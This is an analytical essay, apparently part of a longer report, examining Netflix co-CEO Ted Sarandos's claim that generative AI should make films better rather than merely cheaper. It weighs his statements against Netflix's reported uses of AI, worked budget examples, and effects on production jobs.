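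### How his position developed

Sarandos preferred "better" to "cheaper" well before the InterPositive deal. In April 2025 the director James Cameron said on a podcast that studios had to halve the cost of visual effects for big effects films to survive. He said he wanted to do this by having artists finish shots twice as fast, not by laying off half the staff. On Netflix's earnings call that month, Sarandos replied that he saw a bigger opportunity in making films "10% better" than in making them 50% cheaper. This made Cameron's proposal sound more drastic than it was, because if effects account for 40% of a film's budget, halving their cost makes the film 20% cheaper.

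Three months later Sarandos said AI could help creators make films and series "better, not just cheaper", according to Ngo (2025), in *Netflix confirms AI use to produce shows ‘10x faster’*. By saying "just", he kept lower costs among the benefits. In February 2026, while explaining why Netflix's share price had fallen, he predicted that AI would be "an amazing creator tool", according to TheWrap's *Ted Sarandos Blames Netflix Stock Decline on WBD Bidding War*. On 7 December 2026 he told a UBS investor conference that "there's a way bigger business in better movies" than in cheaper ones, according to Bryant (2026), in *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made David Fincher’s ‘Cliff Booth’ Possible*.

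By then, Sarandos had been making the same point to shareholders and journalists for twenty months, so he did not invent it to defend the purchase of InterPositive.

His statements about jobs have varied more. In May 2024 he told The New York Times that AI would not take people's jobs, but added, "The person who uses AI well might take your job" (Confino, 2024, *Netflix CEO says AI won’t replace writers or take your job*). A worker replaced that way still loses the job, and if one compositor with good software can do the work of three, two people may lose theirs.

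Sarandos was more reassuring about great writers and actors. He said he had "more faith in humans" than to think an AI program could write a better screenplay than a great writer or replace a great performance. Most working writers and actors are not great, and he did not say how AI would compare with a competent writer on an ordinary series.

On an earnings call later in 2024, he compared AI with the move from hand-drawn to computer animation. He said that animation "didn't get cheaper, it got better" and that more people work in it than ever before. The A.V. Club's *Netflix's CEO on AI*, which reported the remarks, does not take the first claim for granted. Even if both claims are true, the comparison should worry anyone whose skills can be copied by software. Disney laid off many of its hand-drawn animators in the early 2000s and closed its Florida animation studio in 2004. Some learned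 to work on computers, but growth elsewhere in animation did not restore the others' old jobs.

By December 2026, Sarandos acknowledged that AI had reduced some work. In Bryant's paraphrase, he said that on *Cliff Booth* it had cut only some of the menial technical labour, while the creative work remained entirely human. Inquisitr's *Ted Sarandos says Netflix 'can't just write the biggest check' for talent* (2026) reports that he also said nobody would be able to produce a movie by typing prompts. In March he had named lighting technicians among the people good work still requires. Lighting is both technical and creative, so his later distinction leaves unclear which category their work falls into.

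### The argument in steps

Sarandos's remarks to Politico and elsewhere amount to this argument:

1. Viewers choose what to watch by how good it is, and do not care what it cost to make.
2. Competition for viewers is intense, so Netflix needs every film and series to be good.
3. A saving that leaves a film no better wins no viewers, and a saving that makes it worse loses them.
4. Good films need writers, actors and technicians, so replacing them with AI would make films worse.
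5. Netflix therefore has nothing to gain by replacing them.

The claim that viewers ignore production costs is easier to accept for Netflix than for most businesses. A shoemaker that cuts its costs can sell cheaper shoes and win customers, but Netflix subscribers pay the same monthly fee whether they watch a $5 million comedy or a $200 million thriller.

Sarandos has also offered some evidence that viewers reject work made entirely by AI. In a 2026 interview in New Delhi, he said audience engagement fell by 70 per cent at a large Chinese maker of micro-dramas (serials in very short episodes) after it switched to AI-generated shows, according to Moore's *Netflix Co-CEO Ted Sarandos Talks AI*. He blamed a "lack of humanity". Moore does not name the company, and bad scripts or crude animation could also have driven viewers away. Sarandos said only that the pattern "seems to be true for now".

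The argument is weakest where it concludes that Netflix has nothing to gain because savings win no viewers. A company can profit from a saving without attracting more viewers. According to Inquisitr, Sarandos himself told investors at the UBS conference that "you can grow revenue and profits without growing engagement". Netflix's revenue had risen 13 per cent in the first half of 2026, while total viewing time grew by 2 per cent.

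Savings can also help Netflix compete, because it can spend them on more films and series. In July 2026 Sarandos told investors that the money AI saves "will likely be reinvested into more content on the service", according to Fortune. People may subscribe for the range of titles as well as the quality of each one, so a lower cost per title could win subscribers. Competition gives Netflix another reason to watch its costs, especially if Amazon can make five films for the price of one, as Albert Cheng has suggested.

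Whether "10% better" is preferable to "50 per cent cheaper" depends heavily on assumptions. Suppose a film costs $100 million and is worth $300 million to Netflix through the subscribers it attracts or keeps. Halving the cost gains Netflix $50 million. If a film that is 10 per cent better is worth 10 per cent more, improving it gains $30 million. At the same cost, improving the film would be the better choice only if it were worth more than $500 million.

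Sarandos could reply that a film's value does not rise in proportion to its quality. A small improvement might turn a film that people abandon halfway into one they recommend to friends, and so increase its audience by far more than 10 per cent. That is plausible because a few hits attract much of the attention. But nobody knows before release which improvement will have that effect, while a producer can see a saving in the budget straight away, which gives the saving an advantage when the two compete for approval.

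### Work that viewers don't notice

Even if quality mattered as much as Sarandos says, his argument would protect people only where viewers can tell human work from AI work. He came close to saying this himself in 2024, when he said that AI would not replace great performances and that he did not believe "we won't be able to tell the difference", according to Business Insider's *Netflix chief doesn't think AI programs are going to replace writers* (2024).

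Wire removal is a clear case in which they may not. If software removes a stunt performer's wires as cleanly as a paint artist, the audience sees the same shot either way. Netflix then has no quality reason to choose the artist, and it has a reason to use the software because it costs less. Rotoscoping and small continuity repairs are similar. This work is invisible when done well, so even viewers who love the film won't notice if the people who do it are gone.

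Sarandos's own description of audiences supports this. On the 2024 earnings call, The A.V. Club reported, he said that viewers mainly want to connect with the story, and that they are unlikely to care what a production cost and may not care about the technology behind it. This is good news for leading actors, because viewers connect with them, but it also means that audiences will not object when paint artists are replaced.

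Sarandos could give two good replies. First, viewers who cannot point to a faulty shot may still feel that a film looks poorly made, and small errors add up over two hours. Second, an experienced artist may catch errors that software makes and a hurried editor misses. This is a reason to keep skilled people checking the work, though probably fewer than it takes to do it all by hand.

The other reply is that if studios stop hiring beginners, they could run short of the senior artists whose work viewers do notice. But that harm would take years to appear and would affect every studio, while the studio that used the software would save money immediately. So Netflix could reasonably hope that somebody else would train the next generation.

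His argument will also protect less human work as the software improves. It protects dubbing today because Sarandos thinks viewers can hear what AI lacks. AI-generated close-ups are a harder case. Some people at early screenings of *Cliff Booth* thought they could spot AI, but studios will keep using it for such shots if viewers stop noticing it in later versions of the software.

No Film School's *Netflix's Ted Sarandos Offers an Interesting Perspective on AI Use* welcomed his optimism about AI as a tool but, rather than rely on it, argued that the law would have to define which work humans must do, because companies "will always prioritize money over humans". "Always" is too strong, as Netflix's use of human voice actors shows. But the conclusion is sound for work that viewers don't notice, because concern for quality gives Netflix no reason to keep people in those jobs.

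### A worked example: halving the reshoots

Reshoots involve the largest sums. According to Moore's account of the New Delhi interview, reshoots and pick-ups typically take up to 20 per cent of a film or series budget. Moore does not quote Sarandos giving this figure, and it is a maximum, so many productions will spend much less. Reshoots are expensive because crews may have to rebuild sets, and actors may have to fly back months later, sometimes after changing their appearance for another part.

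Sarandos said InterPositive's tool could supply a quick pick-up shot "almost like a visual effect". He said it uses only the film's own data and had been to "film school" instead of learning from everything ever made. "Film school" seems to refer to the soundstage footage, but he left out the open models that Affleck said the company had built on.

In a hypothetical example, a film has a budget of $100 million, including $20 million for reshoots, the maximum in Moore's account. InterPositive's software makes half of the reshoots unnecessary, which saves $10 million after paying for the software and its operators. The table shows how that money would have been divided among the people and businesses who earned it, and one way the production could spend it on the same film instead. The divisions are invented, but each column adds up to $10 million.

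| Who earns the money | If the reshoots go ahead | If the production spends the saving on the same film |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | $3 million | $2 million, for extra days in the main shoot |
| Shooting crew | $3 million | $2 million, for the same extra days |
| Set builders and stage owners | $2 million | $1 million, for a more detailed set |
| Airlines, hotels and equipment hire firms | $2 million | Nothing |
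| Editors, VFX artists and musicians | Nothing | $5 million, for more time on the finished film |

If Netflix spends the money this way, it still pays out $100 million, and the film may well be better. This outcome best fits Sarandos's argument. Actors and shooting crew together lose $2 million, while post-production workers and musicians gain $5 million. A VFX artist could therefore benefit from software that takes some work away from VFX artists elsewhere.

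If Netflix keeps the saving, the film costs $90 million and Netflix pays out $10 million less in pay and fees. Viewers see the same film, provided the generated shots are as good as the ones they replace. Sarandos would be right that the saving attracted no viewers, but Netflix would be $10 million better off and the crew $3 million worse off.

The money could also go to other productions. According to Moore, Sarandos said in New Delhi that savings would go back onto the screen, which seems to mean the same film, but his July statement about "more content on the service" suggests other titles. An extra $10 million could pay for half of a $20 million film, which would need actors and a crew. But Netflix makes films in many countries, so the effect on the industry as a whole might be neutral while a camera assistant in Los Angeles loses two weeks' income to one in Seoul.

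There is some reason to believe Netflix would reinvest the money. If it sets its yearly budget for films and series in advance, a saving on one film leaves more for the others. But it could reduce the next year's budget if it decides it needs less money to make the same number of films. By July, Netflix had already reported measured savings from AI on one production.

The actors' contract could also change who bears the loss. If the studio still owes the actors half of their $3 million for days of work that the software replaces, the saving falls to $8.5 million. The shooting crew, which has no such claim, still loses $3 million, but that becomes 35 per cent of the saving instead of 30 per cent.

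Sarandos's case is strongest for shots that a production could not have afforded to film. A director with a $2 million budget and no money for pick-ups might use the software to add a missing close-up. The film would be better, and no crew would lose a day's work, because nobody was going to hire one. But productions already pay for the reshoots in Moore's 20 per cent, so any money the software saves on those is money that somebody now earns.

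## Has Netflix's use of AI since then matched what Sarandos said?

Sarandos told Politico that speed and savings matter only if AI also makes the work better. Netflix already had one example, from a series released ten months before it bought InterPositive.

### A falling building in Buenos Aires

On 30 April 2025, Netflix released *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science-fiction series about the survivors of a deadly snowfall. On an earnings call that July, Sarandos revealed that the production had used generative AI to make a sequence in which a building collapses in Buenos Aires. He called it the first such footage to appear in the finished version of a Netflix series or film. He also said that the team, which included Eyeline, had completed the sequence ten times faster than it could have with conventional effects tools, and that the series could not have afforded it otherwise.

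This example supports what Sarandos said. A series with a modest budget got a spectacular shot, and if it couldn't have paid for the shot any other way, no effects house lost the job. But the tenfold figure comes from Netflix, and Sarandos didn't say how many days the work took. The figure could cover the whole job, including planning and corrections, or only the part done by a computer.

Sarandos said that the creators and the audience were thrilled, which is weak evidence of quality. The first viewers at least weren't reacting to the technology, because the series had been out for eleven weeks before he mentioned AI. But they were reacting to six episodes, so their enthusiasm is little evidence of how good one collapsing building looked.

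### *The American Experiment*

A year later Netflix had a larger example in *The American Experiment*, a five-episode documentary described in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026). The documentary contains 17 minutes of what Sarandos called AI-enhanced footage. On Netflix's 16 July earnings call, he said the production had made those minutes "twice as fast and at half the cost of previous options" (Netflix, 2026).

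He did not explain who had measured this or what the "previous options" were. The footage probably includes battles, because Netflix listed historical battle sequences among the uses of AI in this series and two others, according to IBC (2026). The American Revolution predates photography, so a documentary-maker who wants to show a battle has to hire re-enactors and a crew, commission conventional effects, or use paintings. If Netflix was comparing AI with a re-enactment, then extras, costume makers and camera operators missed out on work; if it was comparing AI with conventional effects, VFX artists did.

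Both parts of the claim may also come from the production paying for fewer days of work. Effects work costs money mainly for people's time, so a team that finishes in half the days will cost roughly half as much.

The twofold speedup is much smaller than the tenfold one, though the tasks differed and a ratio from one doesn't carry over neatly to the other. The twofold figure is probably a better guide to everyday use because it covers 17 minutes of footage, while the tenfold figure comes from one sequence that Netflix chose in order to announce a first.

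Sarandos also said that AI had let the makers expand the series in ways that "just wouldn't have been feasible before". That is hard to reconcile with AI having saved money. Suppose the footage would have cost $4 million by conventional methods and cost $2 million with AI. If Netflix would otherwise have paid the $4 million, it saved $2 million, and other people lost $2 million of work. If it would otherwise have left the footage out, it saved nothing and spent an extra $2 million to add 17 minutes to the series. Each case may apply to part of the footage, but Sarandos gave no breakdown.

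He offered no evidence of quality beyond the wider scope, and more footage can either improve a documentary or pad it. Accuracy matters too, since a battle can look splendid even if the soldiers wear the wrong uniforms, and viewers are more likely to take what they see as fact in a documentary than in a thriller. *The American Experiment* therefore has figures for the two things Sarandos said don't matter by themselves, but none for quality, which he said does matter.

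### About 300 titles

Netflix told shareholders in July that productions had used generative AI in "roughly 300 of our titles" in 2026, mostly in post-production, according to Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* (2026). Sarandos gave about the same number in New Delhi, Moore reports.

The number shows that the technology has spread through Netflix's productions, but not how much each one uses it. The uses Sarandos listed on the July call included set references, shot planning and pre-visualisation (rough versions of scenes that a director uses to prepare a shoot). A production that used AI only to make a few reference pictures for a set designer may therefore count as much as one that used it to create a battle. The director Danny Boyle has spoken of "about 30 seconds" of AI in a forthcoming Netflix film, according to GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck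 used AI for "lots of things"*. That film would add one to the total, as would a series with 17 minutes of AI.

Sarandos distrusts using AI for its own sake. In New Delhi he advised other chief executives to work out how AI would improve their business before adopting it, and he criticised Meta for rewarding employees who "burn through tokens", the units AI companies use to measure and bill for usage. He also said that a cheaper method "may be harmful if it doesn't make a better product". A count of 300 titles can't show whether Netflix has followed that advice.

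Netflix did claim an improvement. In the part of the shareholder letter that IBC quotes, it wrote that the tools deliver "higher quality output more quickly and at a lower cost than traditional methods". It also wrote that "in some cases" productions would have had to leave out important shots without AI. On the call that day, Sarandos said this was true "in many of the cases". The difference matters for VFX artists' jobs. "Some" is the safer reading because companies usually check shareholder letters more carefully than spoken answers.

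Besides *The American Experiment*, Netflix named *Glory*, from India, and *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, from Brazil. Productions in those countries usually have less money than Hollywood ones, so it is more plausible that they would have gone without some of their crowds and battles if they hadn't used AI. But three examples that Netflix picked can't represent 300 titles, and on the call Sarandos gave speed and cost figures for only one of them.

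### What happens to the savings?

Sarandos made his July remarks in answer to Sean Diffley, a Morgan Stanley analyst, who asked about the early lessons of the InterPositive deal. Diffley also asked whether AI might reduce Netflix's $20 billion budget for films and series, or whether the savings were more likely to go into "more content and better compensating talent". Sarandos replied that they would probably go into more content, but didn't address pay.

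Netflix's accounts don't show whether this is happening. Gerut reports that the company's spending on films and series rose from $16.2 billion in 2024 to $17.1 billion in 2025 and could reach $20 billion in 2026. Netflix could be putting savings from AI into new titles, or AI could be saving very little while the company buys more, including live events.

Netflix could also return some of the savings to shareholders. In the three months to the end of June, it spent a quarterly record of $4.7 billion buying back its own shares, partly with the fee it had received over Warner. Spence Neumann, the finance chief, told investors on the same call that Netflix invests in the business and returns "excess cash" to shareholders. Sarandos said only that savings would "likely" go into content, so returning some of them to shareholders would not break a promise.

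### Netflix's reports on InterPositive

In its April *Q1 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Netflix said only that it had acquired InterPositive to give creators "a broader set of GenAI tools". In July, Sarandos told Diffley, "It's early days for InterPositive," before moving on to generative AI in general.

That was a fair answer four months after Netflix bought a tool it admitted was unfinished. But it means the results he went on to describe can't be attributed to InterPositive in particular. He pointed out that Netflix also has Eyeline and an animation lab, and that all three work together. He didn't say which tools produced the 17 minutes, or how many of the 300 titles used InterPositive's software. He did praise the speed InterPositive's team was bringing to Netflix.

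Netflix reported its next results on 20 October. *Netflix posts higher Q3 profit but revenue growth worries pull shares lower* (Ortutay and Chapman, 2026) focuses on advertising, where Netflix had lowered its forecast, and on slower growth. Sarandos's answer to Diffley is still the fullest public progress report on InterPositive, but it gives no figures for the software's speed, cost or quality.

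That month, Netflix announced that Peter Rice would replace Bela Bajaria as head of content from 26 October. In March, Bajaria had assured artists that they would keep control of their work. Rice may well agree, but artists will now have to trust someone who didn't make that promise.

### *Animals*

Affleck directed, co-wrote and stars in the thriller *Animals*, which reached Netflix on 9 October. It looked like the public's first chance to see the technology Netflix had bought.

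Affleck discussed the film's use of AI at Bloomberg's Screentime conference on 30 September. *Ben Affleck Walks Back Matt Damon's 'Claim' Netflix Demanded Plot Repetition* (Cheng, 2026) confirms the date. He said he had used AI "for lots of things" but was reluctant to identify them. Фильм Про's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*, a post on a Russian film site that draws on Deadline's coverage, adds that AI had let the production move faster, mainly in post-production, and do things it could not otherwise have done. These are the same two benefits that Sarandos had claimed for *El Eternauta*, again without a figure.

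His comparison with a magician who won't reveal the tricks holds only until people have seen the film. Effects companies often publish "breakdowns" after a film comes out, short videos that show what the camera recorded before effects were added, and audiences seem to enjoy them. Affleck could do the same for *Animals* without spoiling anything for people who have already watched it. He wasn't completely silent about his use of AI. *Ben Affleck on 'Radically' Reworking 'Animals'* (Chitwood, 2026), an interview that TheWrap published on the day of release, lists what he used AI for among its subjects.

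It isn't clear whether Affleck used InterPositive's software on *Animals*. The A.V. Club assumed he did, writing that "of course he would", but cited no source. The guess is reasonable, since Affleck founded the company, advises Netflix and was making the film for Netflix. But he could also have used Netflix's other tools, and in his reported remarks at the conference he talked about AI without naming any of them. *Animals* is therefore more a test of Affleck's approach to AI than of InterPositive's software.

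The description of the film as an ethical use of AI has equally little support, since Affleck's phrase "a very human movie" describes its story. Whether a film used AI ethically depends more on whether the actors agreed to any changes, where the model's training footage came from, and what happened to the people who used to do the work.

He also compared AI to earlier advances, calling it "another form of computing", according to The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck says he used AI 'for lots of things' in 'Animals'* (2026). AI is a form of computing, but film-makers can use earlier forms well or badly too, so the comparison doesn't settle the ethical question.

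The press first reacted to these remarks, not to the film. The A.V. Club wrote on 1 October, eight days before the release, that such tools do post-production work which a trained employee might otherwise do "for things like money and benefits". GamesRadar+ called AI an "unfortunate buzzword" the same day. Critics and viewers who later watched *Animals* could judge the acting and the plot, but they couldn't fairly judge AI's contribution unless they knew which shots involved it. Reviews of the film, good or bad, wouldn't prove whether AI had helped or harmed it. Some viewers of *Cliff Booth* thought they could see AI at work. If nobody notices it in *Animals*, that would be a success by Sarandos's standard.

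*Animals* was also an easy test of the claim that the artist decides. According to Cheng, Affleck said Netflix had given him no notes on the film. As director and star, he could approve changes to his own performance without asking anyone. A first-time director with an anxious producer would be a much harder test.

### Could Netflix show that the work is better?

The table sets out what Netflix and Affleck have offered on each point.

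| Case | Speed | Cost | Quality | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *El Eternauta* | Ten times faster | Otherwise unaffordable, with no sum given | Sarandos said creators and viewers were thrilled | No figure |
| *The American Experiment* | Twice as fast | Half the cost, with no sum given | Wider scope, with no test of the result | No figure |
| About 300 titles in 2026 | Faster, with no overall figure | Lower, with no overall figure | "Higher quality", with no measure given | No figure |
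| *Animals* | Faster, by Affleck's account | No figure | Affleck called it "a very human movie" | No figure for this film |

The quality column contains only opinions from people with an interest in the answer. Netflix does measure quality privately, using what it calls its "primary internal quality engagement metric", and it reported in April that this had reached a record high. InterPositive can't have contributed much, since Netflix had owned it for less than four weeks when the reported quarter ended. In July Greg Peters, Netflix's other chief executive, said that the company had spent years developing the metric and would not publish the details because they give it an advantage over competitors. He didn't say whether titles made with AI do better or worse on it.

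Outsiders have to rely mostly on viewing hours, which are a poor substitute. Netflix itself argued in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) that hours vary in value. It said live programmes would probably take just over 5 per cent of its content spending in 2026 and bring in about 1 per cent of viewing, yet they accounted for six of its ten best days for new subscribers in five years. Hours also depend much more on a title's subject, stars and publicity than on how its crowd scenes were made. Netflix also plans to publish its viewing report once a year instead of twice from 2027, according to Gerut.

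A better test would be an A/B test, like the ones Netflix already runs on dubbing, comparing a sequence made with AI to the same sequence made by hand. Paying for the handmade version as well would cancel the saving, but Netflix would only need to do this for a few sequences, and a company that plans to use AI on hundreds of titles a year could afford that. The difference might be too small to detect in a single shot, so the test would work best on something long, such as the 17 minutes in *The American Experiment*.

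Even that test would miss what Sarandos usually seems to mean by "better". Most of his examples are productions that gained a shot they couldn't otherwise have had. *El Eternauta* should therefore be compared with the same series without the collapsing building, and most people would probably prefer the version with it. In that sense, his claim is plausible for *El Eternauta* and for parts of *The American Experiment*. It has much less support where AI replaces work that Netflix would have paid for anyway, because there the film gains nothing unless the AI version is at least as good, and Netflix has published no comparison.

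### The October layoffs

Netflix has also cut jobs since the deal, though not on film sets. On 14 October Sarandos and Peters told employees the company would lay off about 6 per cent of its workforce, nearly 1,000 people out of roughly 16,000. The product, technology, legal and human resources teams would lose the most, according to ABC News' *Netflix is laying off 6% of its workforce* (2026). The cuts were Netflix's largest since 2022, when it laid off around 450 to 500 people, according to The A.V. Club's *Netflix axes 1,000 jobs* (2026). They also affected people who commission programmes. C21Media's *Senior TV and film execs on their way out* (2026) names Lisa Lang McMullen, Carolina Garcia and James Oh among the departing American television executives.

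The explanations on record for the cuts are about growth and priorities. Sarandos and Peters wrote that business was strong but that Netflix had to be "disciplined about where we prioritize our people and resources". *25 years ago, Netflix laid off a third of its employees* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a company with plenty of money and a growth problem, whose shares had lost 42 per cent of their value in twelve months. The A.V. Club cites an earlier report by Puck, a news site, that Netflix was restructuring in response to stagnant streaming numbers and the falling share price. Two weeks before the cuts, at the same conference where Affleck discussed *Animals*, Sarandos said that "we're not growing as fast as I want us to".

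Neither ABC News nor The A.V. Club gives AI as a cause of the layoffs, and Netflix declined to comment beyond the memo. There is no basis here for linking the layoffs to AI, let alone to InterPositive, so they aren't evidence for or against what Sarandos told Politico. Even if there were a link, they would be a poor measure of it, because most of the editors, VFX artists and camera crews who make Netflix's films work project by project for production companies and effects houses. They aren't among Netflix's 16,000 employees, so its headcount would stay the same even if software halved their work.
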